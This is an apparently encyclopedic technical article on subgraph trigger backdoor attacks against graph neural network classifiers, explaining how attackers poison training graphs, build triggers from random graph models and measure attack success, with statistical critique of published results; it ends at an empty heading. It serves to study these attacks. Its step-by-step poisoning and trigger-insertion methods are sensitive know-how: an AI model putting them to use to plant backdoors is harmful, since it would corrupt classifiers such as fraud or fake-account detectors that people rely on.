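# Subgraph trigger backdoors in graph classification models

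## Graph classifiers and what a backdoor does to them

A subgraph trigger backdoor is a hidden fault that an attacker plants in a graph classification model. The attacker inserts a small pattern of nodes and edges, called the trigger, into some of the training graphs and gives those graphs a label of the attacker's choosing, called the target label. The trained model then classifies ordinary graphs much as it would have without the attack, but tends to return the target label for any graph that contains the trigger. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) described this attack for whole-graph classification in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* and tested it on data about Bitcoin fraud, fake Twitter accounts and scientific collaboration. Later work has mostly kept the same approach, and according to *BadImplant* (2026), almost all existing backdoors for graph classification replace part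 of a graph with a trigger.

### Graphs and their labels

A graph consists of a set of nodes V and a set of edges E that join pairs of nodes. The neighbourhood of a node v, written N(v), is the set of nodes that share an edge with it. In the notation of the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024), a graph with n nodes has an adjacency matrix A, an n × n table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. Each node may also have features, a short vector of numbers that describes it, and these vectors are the rows of the node feature matrix X.

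Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, while node classification assigns a label to each node inside a larger graph. The Bitcoin data was released for node classification and later converted for graph classification. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released a single network of 203,769 transactions joined by 234,355 payment flows. It marks 4,545 transactions as illicit and 42,019 as licit and leaves the rest unlabelled, and the task was to label individual transactions. Zhang and colleagues took 658 of the labelled transactions and built a separate ego network around each one, a small graph containing the transaction and those that exchanged Bitcoin with it. These graphs average 11.53 nodes, and the label (0 for illicit, 1 for licit) applies to the whole graph. Weber's data has 166 features per transaction, but Zhang and colleagues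 used only each node's degree, the number of edges it has, so the classifier relies only on the graph's structure.

Molecules can also be represented as graphs, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. The Mutagenicity dataset, which Xu, Xue and Picek (2021) used in *Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks*, holds 4,337 molecules with about 30 atoms and 31 bonds each. Each molecule is labeled by whether it is a mutagen, a compound that causes genetic mutations.

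### From a graph to a label

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a vector of features for each node. In every layer, each node combines its neighbours' vectors with its own, so after k layers a node's vector reflects everything within k edges of it. A readout function then merges all the node vectors into one vector for the graph. A small conventional neural network maps this vector to a label, using a final softmax to turn scores into class probabilities.

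The GNN that recurs most in the attack experiments is the graph isomorphism network, or GIN, from Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* Its update for node v in layer k is

$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(k)}\Big( (1+\epsilon^{(k)}) \cdot h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)} \Big)$$

where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the node's vector after layer k and MLP is a small feed-forward network with trained weights. The number ε, either learned or fixed at zero, sets how heavily the node's own vector counts against those of its neighbours. For the readout, Xu and colleagues pool the node vectors of each layer separately and join the results end to end. Their basic design pools by summing, although they switched to averages on social networks because test accuracy was better.

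In a toy example, three nodes form a row, degree is the only feature, ε is zero and there is no MLP. The features are 1, 2 and 1. After one layer, each end node holds 1 + 2 = 3 and the middle node holds 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the summed readout is 10. If an added edge closes the triangle, every feature becomes 2, every node holds 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 after the layer, and the readout is 18. A trigger likewise rewires a handful of nodes, which changes their degrees, then the sums at their neighbours, and then the vector that reaches the classifier.

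None of these figures depends on the order of the nodes in the adjacency matrix, because renumbering the nodes only reorders the node vectors, and the readout sums them to the same total. An attacker can always put an image trigger in the bottom right-hand corner, but a graph has no equivalent fixed position, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, the graphs in one dataset also differ in size. The model therefore has to recognize the trigger by its connections and features, wherever it lies in the host graph.

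Sums also preserve counts, which averages lose. If every neighbour has the same feature, the average over two neighbours equals the average over three. On a Reddit benchmark where all nodes had identical features, networks that averaged over neighbours scored 50.0%, no better than guessing between two classes, while GIN scored 92.4%. Xu and colleagues prove that no network that gathers information from neighbours in this way, GIN included, can separate two graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test fails to separate. The test repeatedly relabels nodes according to their neighbours' labels. In practice this limit should rarely protect a model from a trigger, since the test distinguishes most graphs in the common benchmarks, as *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) notes.

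### Two goals

Write Φₒ for a model trained on clean data, Φ for the backdoored model, G for a graph, G′ for the same graph with the trigger inserted, and yₜ for the target label. Xu, Xue and Picek state the attacker's aims as two equations:

$$\Phi(G') = y_t, \qquad \Phi(G) = \Phi_o(G)$$

The first equation expresses effectiveness, meaning that the trigger produces the target label. The second expresses evasiveness, meaning that the two models behave alike without the trigger. The attacker needs evasiveness because a developer who finds poor accuracy on clean data may never deploy the model. Taken literally, the second equation requires more than the experiments usually check. They compare accuracies, and two models can be equally accurate but misclassify different graphs.

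Adversarial examples, unlike backdoors, leave the model unchanged. The attacker takes a trained classifier and looks for changes to a particular test graph that will make the classifier err. Zhang and colleagues observe that such attacks need a separately optimised change for each graph and have limited success when the attacker does not know the model. A backdoor attacker does most of the work before training and can then use one trigger on every test graph. Poisoning that only lowers accuracy also tampers with the training data, but unlike a good backdoor, it causes errors on clean graphs that an ordinary validation set will reveal.

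### What the attacker can do

In the usual threat model, the attacker controls only a fraction of the training graphs, called the poisoning rate γ, and no other part of training. The attacker inserts the trigger into each of these host graphs by replacing the connections among a few of its nodes, then changes the graph's label to the target label. The developer, unaware of the poisoning, trains on the clean and poisoned graphs together. Later the attacker inserts the trigger into a graph of their own, such as the ego network of a fake account, and submits it for classification. Zhang and colleagues give crowdsourced training data as a realistic opportunity for this attack, because malicious users can contribute poisoned graphs.

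Zhang and colleagues' Twitter dataset consists of the ego networks of 1,481 users, labelled 0 for fake and 1 for genuine, with 987 in the training set. At their default poisoning rate of 5%, the attacker picks about 49 training graphs at random from both classes, inserts the trigger into each, and labels them all "genuine". Roughly half already have that label, so relabelling changes only about 25 graphs, and the others differ from the originals only in the inserted trigger.

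Other studies assume an attacker with more control over the model. In *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), the attacker publishes a tampered pre-trained GNN, which the victim fine-tunes for their own task. The attack also tailors the trigger to each graph. It achieved success rates above 91.4% on graph classification with accuracy losses under 1.4%, but these figures are not comparable to results from poisoning a few dozen training graphs, because this attacker sets the model's weights directly.

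The usual threat model may give attackers too much freedom to edit molecules. Chemical software checks a molecule's record before any model trains on it, and arbitrary rewiring of atoms often breaks the rules on how many bonds an atom can form. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, applied such a check to several existing attacks and counted every rejected molecule as a failure. Many of the attacks lost much of their apparent success, so success rates from unrestricted edits to molecules can overstate the practical danger. The same group then built an attack from chemically valid fragments that passed the check and still worked, so the check is not a general defence.

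### Measuring success

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test graphs from other classes that receive the target label once the attacker has inserted the trigger. For m such graphs,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\Phi(G'_i) = y_t\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the accuracy of the clean model on unaltered test graphs, and backdoor accuracy is the accuracy of the backdoored model on those same unaltered graphs. Clean accuracy minus backdoor accuracy gives the clean accuracy drop. In one comparison on Twitter, Zhang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 0.71, a backdoor accuracy of 0.69 and an ASR of 0.82, so the drop is 0.02. Usage varies between papers. *GRAFT* (2026), on backdoors in classifiers that inspect circuit designs, gives the name "backdoor accuracy" to performance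 on inputs that do contain the trigger.

An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline. A classifier that is right 71% of the time mislabels many clean graphs, and it gives some of them the target label without any attack. Zhang and colleagues measured this baseline, along with two intermediate cases in which the trigger appears only in the training graphs or only in the test graphs. The third dataset, COLLAB, contains researchers' collaboration networks from three fields of physics.

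| Share of non-target test graphs given the target label | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger anywhere | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Trigger in training graphs only | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Trigger in test graphs only | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Trigger in both (the ASR) | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

ASR is similar across the three datasets, but it exceeds the first-row rate by 0.63 on Twitter and by only 0.38 on Bitcoin, where the clean model already misclassifies two in five illicit transactions as licit. The third row is a stricter baseline because it measures the effect of the rewiring on a model that was never trained on the trigger. On COLLAB, the rewiring alone brings the rate to 0.52, which leaves 0.23 for the learned association between trigger and label. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rates in the two middle rows to a general loss of accuracy. With two classes, any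 mistake on a non-target graph yields the target label, and in COLLAB the target class has the most training graphs, so the model's mistakes tend towards that class.

The second row also gives a rough estimate of how many graphs the trigger switches. On Twitter, the backdoored model gives the target label to 28% of the non-target graphs without a trigger. To reach 82%, the trigger must switch at least another 54%, which is three quarters of the remaining 72%. The same calculation for Bitcoin gives 60%.

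### How precise an attack success rate is

An ASR is a proportion counted on a limited number of graphs, and a different sample of test graphs would have given a somewhat different value. If the test graphs are independent draws, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n graphs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Twitter test set has 245 graphs of fake users, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.82 has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 245), or about 0.025, and a 95% interval of roughly 0.77 to 0.87. The standard error is about 0.040 for an ASR of 0.78 on Bitcoin's 110 non-target test graphs, and about 0.015 for COLLAB, with 866 graphs.

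Comparing two attacks requires a wider margin because both rates carry error. If the rates are treated as independent, two ASRs near 0.82 on Twitter must differ by about 0.07 before the gap exceeds what sampling would commonly produce. On Bitcoin the figure is about 0.11. Comparisons on the same test graphs can be more precise, but only if one knows which graphs each attack switched, and published tables seldom include that. Ego networks from one social network can also share members. If they do, the graphs are not fully independent, and the true error is probably larger than the formula gives.

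Variation between training runs adds to this. Two runs can differ in the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, and a backdoor experiment adds the choice of graphs to poison and, often, a randomly drawn trigger. For clean accuracy this extra variation may be modest. Xu and colleagues report 80.2% for GIN on COLLAB with a standard deviation of 1.9 points across ten test folds of about 500 graphs, and the formula alone gives 1.8. The ASR may not be as steady. Zhang and colleagues give single values without any spread in their tables, and for what appears to be the same attack on Twitter they list a backdoor accuracy of 0.67 in one table and 0.69 in two others.

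Some recent studies, including *GRAFT* and *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), report averages over five runs, and the latter also gives standard deviations for clean accuracy. Averaging reduces the effect of variation between runs, but if all five runs share one test set, it does not reduce the error from testing on only 245 graphs.

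## How a subgraph trigger is put into a graph

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the attacker generates one subgraph of t nodes with randomly chosen edges and uses it as the trigger every time. To insert it into a host graph of ordinary size, the attacker picks t existing nodes and rewires the connections among them to match the trigger, without adding or removing any nodes.

### Replacing the edges among chosen nodes

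The attacker draws a set S of t host nodes uniformly at random and pairs them off at random with the trigger's nodes, so that host node i takes the part of trigger node π(i). If A is the host's adjacency matrix and T the trigger's, the edited graph has the adjacency matrix

$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} T_{\pi(i)\,\pi(j)} & \text{if } i \in S \text{ and } j \in S \\ A_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

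The trigger determines every connection between nodes in S, so an edge the host had there disappears unless the trigger also has it. The edges between S and the rest of the host stay the same, as do the edges among the remaining nodes.

Suppose S consists of nodes a, b and c, joined by edges a–b and b–c, and a also has an edge to a node d outside S. The random pairing maps the trigger's two edges to a–c and b–c. The attacker then deletes a–b, adds a–c, keeps b–c and does not change a–d, so two of the three pairs inside S have changed.

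The attacker does not need to forge node features in these experiments, because the only feature is degree, which is determined by the edges of the edited graph. In the example, a still has degree 2, b falls from 2 to 1, and c rises from 1 to 2. The public GIN code can encode degree as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the position for that degree and 0s elsewhere. With this encoding, gaining an edge moves the 1 to a different position instead of increasing a single number by one.

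Zhang and colleagues set one trigger size for each dataset, φ times the average number of nodes per graph, rounded up. Since the hosts vary in size, a 13-node trigger takes up half of a 26-node graph but only a tenth of a 130-node graph. When a host had fewer nodes than the trigger, they replaced the whole graph with the trigger. If such a test graph receives the target label, this shows only that the model gives that label to the trigger alone. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many hosts they replaced.

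The attacker then relabels the edited graph, and training proceeds as usual. The relabelled graphs otherwise resemble their original class, so the trigger is the shared feature that best predicts the new label. At test time the attacker inserts the same trigger but draws a new set S and pairing, because placement is random by default. The trigger therefore has different neighbours in every graph.

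### How much of a host graph changes

The following rough estimate of the edit's size comes from the dataset averages, not from a measurement by Zhang and colleagues. It assumes that the attacker chooses the nodes at random.

Twitter graphs have 63.10 nodes on average. With φ = 20% this gives 12.62, which rounds up to t = 13, and 13 nodes form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. Let d be the density of the host, the share of its node pairs that have an edge. A pair can change in two ways. It may have no edge in the host but one in the trigger, with probability ρ(1 − d), or an edge in the host but none in the trigger, with probability d(1 − ρ). The expected number of changed pairs is therefore

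$$78\,\big[\rho(1-d) + d(1-\rho)\big]$$

For Twitter, d is 0.523 and the default trigger density ρ is 0.8, so the attacker adds about 30 edges and deletes about 8. This changes about 38 of the roughly 1,960 node pairs in an average Twitter graph, or about 2%. The same calculation gives the following results for the other two datasets.

| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average nodes per graph | 11.53 | 63.10 | 73.49 |
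| Trigger size t at φ = 20% | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Node pairs inside the trigger | 3 | 78 | 105 |
| Average host density | 0.342 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
| Expected changed pairs | 1.8 | 38 | 52 |
| Expected net gain in edges | 1.4 | 22 | 30 |

The number of node pairs the attacker changes in an individual host graph can be far from the average. It is about 48 in a Twitter graph with a density of 0.3 and about 25 in one with a density of 0.8. The Bitcoin trigger has only three nodes and at most three edges, and inserting it changes about two pairs.

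The attacker also leaves the edges between the trigger nodes and the rest of the host graph in place. On Twitter, each of the 13 trigger nodes has on average 6.3 edges to the other twelve before the edit and 9.6 after it, plus about 26 edges to the rest of the graph, so its degree rises from roughly 32 to 36. Most of what a trigger node receives in the first layer of a GIN therefore still comes from outside the trigger and differs from host to host.

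An attacker who contributes graphs to a training set can submit any graph they like. Test graphs are harder to change if the platform builds the ego networks from its own records. An edge in the Twitter data means that two users follow each other, so adding 30 edges among 13 of an account's contacts requires the cooperation of many of them, and most may be strangers to the attacker. A second problem is that the 13 random nodes include the central user in about one graph in five. The edit may then cut that user off from some contacts, who by definition would no longer belong to the network. Zhang and colleagues edit finished graphs, so neither problem affects their success rates.

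### What the edit does to a clean model

The table below shows the earlier rates for Zhang and colleagues' four conditions as changes, which help to separate what the backdoored model learned from the damage the edit would do to any model. Each margin is a 95% interval that treats the rates as independent.

| Share of non-target graphs given the target label | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
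| Clean model, before and after the edit | 0.40 → 0.51 | 0.19 → 0.24 | 0.25 → 0.52 |
| Rise in the clean model | 0.11 ± 0.13 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |
| Backdoored model, before and after the edit | 0.45 → 0.78 | 0.28 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.75 |
| Rise in the backdoored model | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.54 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Backdoored minus clean model, after the edit | 0.27 ± 0.12 | 0.58 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.04 |

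The last row is well above zero on all three datasets, so poisoned training matters in each. On Twitter it accounts for nearly all of the effect. The edit alone has no clear effect on the clean model on Twitter or Bitcoin, though the Bitcoin test set is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

COLLAB is the doubtful case. After the edit, the clean model gives the target label to an additional 27% of the non-target graphs, and the backdoored model to an additional 38%. The difference is only 0.11, with a margin of 0.06. It is smaller than the 0.23 in the last row because poisoning had already made the model more likely to give the target label to graphs without a trigger (0.37 against 0.25). Which figure is fairer depends on how one expects the effects to combine. Subtracting the two rises may understate what the model learned, because a model that already gives the target label to many graphs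 has fewer left to switch. As a share of the graphs that each model had not already given the target label, the net change is 36% for the clean model and 60% for the backdoored one. By either measure, a good part of COLLAB's attack success rate of 0.75 would have occurred without a backdoor.

The difference between the two rises is 0.22 with a margin of 0.18 for Bitcoin, which only just exceeds sampling error, and 0.49 with a margin of 0.10 for Twitter. The evidence for a learned trigger is therefore strongest on Twitter, which Zhang and colleagues also used for several of their further comparisons.

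Zhang and colleagues do not report a control for these figures in which the edit is the same size but does not follow the trigger's pattern, such as adding 30 random edges and deleting 8. If a backdoored model also gave the target label to graphs edited this way, it would have learned to react to a local excess of edges rather than to a particular subgraph.

### The same trigger in other architectures

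None of these steps requires knowledge of the model, so Zhang and colleagues expected the attack to work on different architectures. Besides GIN, they tried two models that shrink the graph before classifying it. SAGPool scores the nodes with a small graph network and discards those with low scores. HGP-SL also drops nodes, then learns new edges among those it keeps. Such a model might in principle discard the trigger before it reaches the classifier.

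| Model, tested on Twitter | ASR | Clean accuracy | Backdoor accuracy | Clean accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| SAGPool | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| HGP-SL | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 |

Neither model offered any visible protection. The highest and lowest success rates differ by 0.03, which is less than one standard error of the difference on 245 test graphs. The drops in clean accuracy, between 0.01 and 0.03 on 494 test graphs, are also too close to tell apart. The comparison supports the claim that the attack works on models other than GIN, but it doesn't show that HGP-SL is more vulnerable than the others. It also covers only one dataset and three similar architectures, all of which pass messages between neighbours.

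### Attaching new nodes instead

An attacker can also attach the trigger as a group of new nodes and leave the host's existing edges unchanged. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *Multi-Targeted Graph Backdoor Attack*, took this approach with BadImplant. They wanted to plant several triggers in one model, each with its own target label, so that the attacker could choose at test time which wrong label a graph receives. They describe this as the first attack of its kind for graph classification. Such attacks already existed for node classification. *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reported success rates of up to 99.72%, and *Attack by Yourself* used subgraph triggers to target several categories.

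BadImplant uses a separate random subgraph as the trigger for each target label. If the dataset has node features, the attacker gives each trigger node random values within a set range; otherwise, node degree again serves as the feature. For each trigger, the attacker takes 5% of the training graphs from every class except the target class, connects the trigger to a random node in each graph with a single edge, and changes the graph's label to the target. The developer then trains on the clean and poisoned graphs together. The default is three triggers, each with a fifth as many nodes as the average graph, or a tenth if the average exceeds 150 nodes.

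The 5% applies to each trigger separately, so the total is larger than in the attack by Zhang and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes that researchers have converted to graphs. Its training set has 45,000 graphs, and three triggers require about 6,000 poisoned graphs. Every poisoned graph also comes from outside the target class, whereas about half of the poisoned Twitter graphs in the earlier attack already had the target label.

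A toy calculation shows why attachment might give a model a steadier signal than replacement. Let the trigger be a triangle x, y, z, with one edge joining x to the host. With degree as the feature, x has degree 3, while y and z have degree 2. If each node adds its neighbours' values to its own, as in a GIN layer without trained weights, y and z both get 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 for any host. Only x's value depends on the host node it is joined to. Further layers carry the host's influence deeper into the trigger, but all of it passes through that one edge. With replacement, every trigger node keeps its old neighbours outside the trigger.

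Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, with the same trigger settings for both. The model was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common architecture that takes a weighted average over neighbours. MNIST contains handwritten digits, also converted from images to graphs. ENZYMES contains proteins, and the two Reddit sets contain online discussions. All figures in the table are percentages, and the three success rates in a cell are for the three triggers.

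| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR, replacement | Accuracy drop | ASR, attachment | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.60 | 2.50, 21.90, 78.12 | 72.54 | 99.82, 99.94, 99.85 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.56 | 99.26, 99.00, 99.52 | 0.89 | 99.95, 99.89, 99.94 | 0.75 |
| ENZYMES | 59.17 | 19.80, 14.00, 75.49 | 34.17 | 93.07, 89.00, 94.11 | 3.34 |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 49.64 | 58.49, 87.00, 57.14 | 0.92 | 99.64, 98.76, 98.72 | 0.50 |
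| Reddit-Multi-5k | 56.56 | 64.04, 82.29, 37.36 | 0.10 | 98.85, 99.25, 96.38 | 0.30 |

The gaps between the methods are too large to be sampling error, except on CIFAR-10. The success rates differ clearly even on ENZYMES, which has only 120 test graphs, although its accuracy drop of 3.34 points under attachment amounts to four graphs.

The method section describes inserting each trigger into the entire test set, which would include graphs already in the target class and so make success easier. However, the ENZYMES rates appear to leave those graphs out, because 89.00% and 14.00% correspond to whole numbers of graphs out of 100 but not out of the full 120.

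Khan and colleagues attribute the failure of replacement to interference among the triggers and distortion of the host graphs. The success rates on MNIST do suggest interference. If a model could not tell the three triggers apart, its three success rates could add up to only about 100%. They add up to 102.5% on MNIST and 109.3% on ENZYMES. On the Reddit datasets the sums are 183.7% and 202.6%, so the model could partly distinguish the triggers there.

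Distortion is a less convincing explanation for the collapse in accuracy on MNIST. By the formula used above for Twitter, replacement changes about 50 pairs in an average MNIST graph, which Khan and colleagues list with 1,393 edges, and about 200 pairs in an average CIFAR-10 graph, with 941 edges. Yet accuracy barely moved on CIFAR-10. The MNIST model classified only 18% of clean digits correctly, and something particular to that training run or its settings may have caused this. The results don't justify concluding that replacement always ruins a model when the attacker plants several triggers, particularly as CIFAR-10, the one dataset on which it worked, consists of the same kind of image graphs as MNIST.

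Reddit-Multi-5k graphs are so sparse that 51 random nodes, the approximate trigger size, have only about six edges among them. Replacement can therefore delete no more than about six of the 595 edges in an average graph, and clean accuracy fell by just 0.10 points, but the attack still did poorly. A more plausible reason than the deleted edges, as in the toy calculation, is that the 51 nodes keep about a hundred edges to the rest of the graph, while an attached trigger has one. Khan and colleagues varied the number of connecting edges from one to five, and every success rate stayed between 99.86% and 99.98%. However, they ran that test on CIFAR-10, where replacement also works, and five edges are far fewer than a hundred.

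The random node features also make the image and protein results harder to interpret. An attached trigger brings its own features into the graph, so a model might detect the trigger from those values and rely little on how its nodes connect. Degree is the only node feature in the Reddit data, so the Reddit results are better evidence that a model can learn an attached subgraph from its connections.

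Khan and colleagues do not report how often a clean model gives the target labels to graphs with an attached trigger, a baseline that was very important on COLLAB. Their use of three target labels partly makes up for this. The three triggers have the same size and expected density, so if they only disrupted a clean model, they would tend to push graphs towards the same wrong label. It would be very hard to get success rates above 96% for three different labels through disruption alone.

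The attack also worked on three other architectures when tested on CIFAR-10. Its success rate was 100% on GIN for all three triggers and above 99.7% on GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT), two other designs that combine information from neighbours. Clean accuracy fell by 0.75 points for GCN, 1.24 for GraphSAGE, 1.70 for GAT and 2.79 for GIN. With 10,000 test graphs, two accuracies near 50 or 60% must differ by about 1.4 points to exceed sampling error, so the drops for GIN and GAT are probably real, while those for GCN and GraphSAGE could be due to chance.

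With ten triggers, one for each class of CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 99.87%, compared with 99.93% for three triggers. Clean accuracy fell by 3.13 points, compared with 0.75 for three. Khan and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the greater number of poisoned graphs. Ten triggers at 5% each produce about 20,000 poisoned graphs for a training set of 45,000.

Attachment keeps the host's own edges, but the change to the graph is still conspicuous. On Reddit-Multi-5k, an average trigger adds about 255 edges, which increases the edge count by more than 40%, and its nodes have about ten neighbours each, compared with a graph average of a little over two. A fraudster on a social network might still find attachment easier, since a group of new accounts can follow one another without anyone else's cooperation. Against a classifier of ego networks like the one for Twitter, a single connecting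 edge would not be enough, because the platform would leave out any new account that had no link of its own to the central user.

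## Triggers drawn from random graph models

The insertion procedure works with any pattern of edges. Zhang and colleagues considered using a complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. They rejected it because a defender could search for complete subgraphs, and a large one would stand out if clean graphs seldom contain any. They instead generated the trigger at random, aiming for one that would be rare in clean data but harder to search for. They used the Erdős–Rényi (ER) model by default and also tried the small-world and preferential-attachment models, which network scientists developed to imitate real networks.

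### How each model builds a trigger

The ER model joins each of the t(t−1)/2 pairs of nodes independently with probability p. The expected density is p, so Zhang and colleagues set p = ρ. The number of edges varies from draw to draw. With t = 13, the size used on Twitter, and ρ = 0.4, the 78 pairs yield 31.2 edges on average, with a standard deviation of √(78 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 4.3. A single draw could easily have 25 edges (a density of 0.32) or 38 (0.49). If a draw has no edges, Zhang and colleagues repeat it.

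The small-world model of Watts and Strogatz starts with the nodes in a ring, where each has an edge to its k nearest neighbours, half of them on either side. Each node therefore has k of its t − 1 possible edges, and the density is k/(t−1). Setting this equal to ρ and rounding up gives Zhang and colleagues' formula,

$$k = \lceil (t-1)\rho \rceil$$

The model then takes each edge in turn and, with a fixed probability, moves one end to a random node. Zhang and colleagues set this probability to 0.8. Rewiring does not change the number of edges.

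For t = 13 and ρ = 0.4, the formula gives k = ⌈4.8⌉ = 5. With an odd k, a node cannot have the same number of neighbours on both sides, and thirteen nodes with five edges each would need 32.5 edges in total. The result therefore depends on how the software handles an odd k. The *watts_strogatz_graph* function in the Python library NetworkX connects each node to only k − 1 = 4 neighbours, so the trigger has 13 × 4 / 2 = 26 edges and a density of 0.33.

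Barabási and Albert's preferential attachment model adds nodes one at a time. In Zhang and colleagues' version, as in NetworkX's *barabasi_albert_graph*, the graph starts with k nodes and no edges. Each new node then attaches to k existing ones, with a preference for nodes that already have many edges. The code in LibreTexts' *Generating BA graphs* picks at random from a list in which each node appears once for every edge it has, which favours nodes of high degree. With k = 4, the fifth node must attach to all four starting nodes. The list then contains each starting node once and the fifth node four times, so the first pick for the sixth node is the fifth node with probability 4/8.

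The formula for k follows from counting edges. After the first k nodes, t − k more arrive and each brings k edges, for a total of k(t−k). A trigger of density ρ needs ρt(t−1)/2 edges, which gives

$$k(t-k) = \frac{\rho\, t(t-1)}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k^2 - tk + \frac{\rho\, t(t-1)}{2} = 0$$

Zhang and colleagues take the smaller solution of this quadratic equation and round it up:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{t - \sqrt{t^2 - 2t(t-1)\rho}}{2} \right\rceil$$

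For t = 13 and ρ = 0.4, the square root is √(169 − 124.8), or about 6.65, and k = ⌈3.18⌉ = 4. The trigger has 4 × 9 = 36 edges and a density of 0.46. Rounding down to k = 3 would have given 30 edges and a density of 0.38, which is closer to the target of 0.4.

The same algebra explains why preferential attachment cannot produce a dense trigger. The product k(t−k) is largest at k = t/2, where it equals t²/4. Beyond that number of edges the term under the square root is negative, so the formula works only if

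$$\rho \le \frac{t}{2(t-1)}$$

For 13 nodes the limit is 0.54, well below the default density of 0.8, so Zhang and colleagues lowered ρ to 0.4 when they compared all three models. The small-world model has no such limit. At ρ = 0.8 it would have k = 10 and 65 edges, for a density of 0.83, so they could also have compared ER and small-world triggers at the default setting.

### The densities the triggers actually have

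The models were meant to produce triggers with different shapes but the same density, though rounding can prevent this when the triggers are this small. The table applies the formulas to each dataset's trigger size, assuming the small-world triggers follow NetworkX's rule for odd k.

| Trigger at ρ = 0.4 | Bitcoin (t = 3) | Twitter (t = 13) | COLLAB (t = 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER: average edges | 1.5 | 31.2 | 42 |
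| Small-world: k, edges | 1, 0 | 5, 26 | 6, 45 |
| Preferential attachment: k, edges | 1, 2 | 4, 36 | 4, 44 |
| Density (ER, small-world, preferential attachment) | 0.51, 0, 0.67 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.46 | 0.40, 0.43, 0.42 |

Bitcoin is the extreme case because its triggers have only three nodes. Under NetworkX's rule, a ring with k = 1 has no edges, so the small-world trigger would be three unconnected nodes, and inserting it would only delete any edges the host had among them. Zhang and colleagues mention repeating an empty draw for ER but not for the other models. Preferential attachment always gives a two-edge path, because the third node can only attach to one end of the single existing edge. After empty draws are discarded, an ER draw is a single edge with probability 0.55, a two-edge path with probability 0.37 and a triangle with probability 0.08. No three-node graph can have a power-law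 degree distribution or be a small world in any useful sense.

On Twitter, the preferential-attachment trigger has ten more edges than the small-world trigger, a difference of 38%. The three models produce nearly equal edge counts only on COLLAB, where they are within three edges of one another. A single ER draw on COLLAB can still differ from the ER average by more than three edges, since the standard deviation is five edges.

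### Which model gave the best attack

Zhang and colleagues found that ER triggers had higher attack success rates than small-world and preferential-attachment triggers. They show the rates in a chart and give only the ranking in the text. With the test sets described earlier, two rates would have to differ by about 0.11 on Bitcoin, 0.07 on Twitter and 0.04 on COLLAB to exceed sampling error. These margins account only for the choice of test graphs. If the attacker uses one fixed trigger from each model, the comparison also depends on which three triggers were drawn, and an unusually effective ER trigger could be mistaken for an advantage of the ER model.

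Density may explain part of the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that denser triggers generally work better, which would put the small-world trigger at a disadvantage on Twitter and, if it was empty, a severe one on Bitcoin. Density could therefore explain why the ER trigger beat the small-world trigger on two datasets. It could not explain why ER also beat the preferential-attachment trigger, which was denser on average on every dataset, unless the benefit of a denser trigger disappears or reverses near the density of the host graph. Zhang and colleagues did see success dip on Twitter when the two densities matched, and the preferential-attachment trigger's density of 0.46 is the closest of the three to the Twitter average of 0.52. COLLAB is the fairest dataset for comparing trigger shapes because the triggers' densities are nearly equal there.

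The later benchmark *Bkd-FedGNN* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2023) tested backdoors in federated learning, where several clients train a shared model on their own data and send only the model's weights to a server. For graph classification, it used triggers from the same three models, triggers from random regular graphs (in which every node has the same degree), and the tailored triggers of *Graph Backdoor*. Combining these with three ways of choosing the host nodes gave 15 attacks for each dataset and GNN, each run five times. In the main results for a GCN, the highest success rate on graph classification was 82.24%, for a small-world trigger, rather than an ER one, placed according to a clustering score. Tailored triggers at random positions reached only about 13.87%, and Liu and colleagues found that pre-generated triggers beat tailored ones on most graph classification tasks.

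The 82.24% figure is the best of several attacks that differ in trigger position as well as shape, so it does not prove that small-world triggers are better. The default trigger size also limits how well the benchmark can compare shapes. It is a tenth of the average number of nodes, or four nodes or fewer on four of the six datasets. The AIDS molecules average 15.69 nodes, so their triggers have at most two, and the only way to connect two nodes is with a single edge. On datasets like these, the random graph models differ mostly in how many edges they give the trigger.

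### Do ER triggers look less natural?

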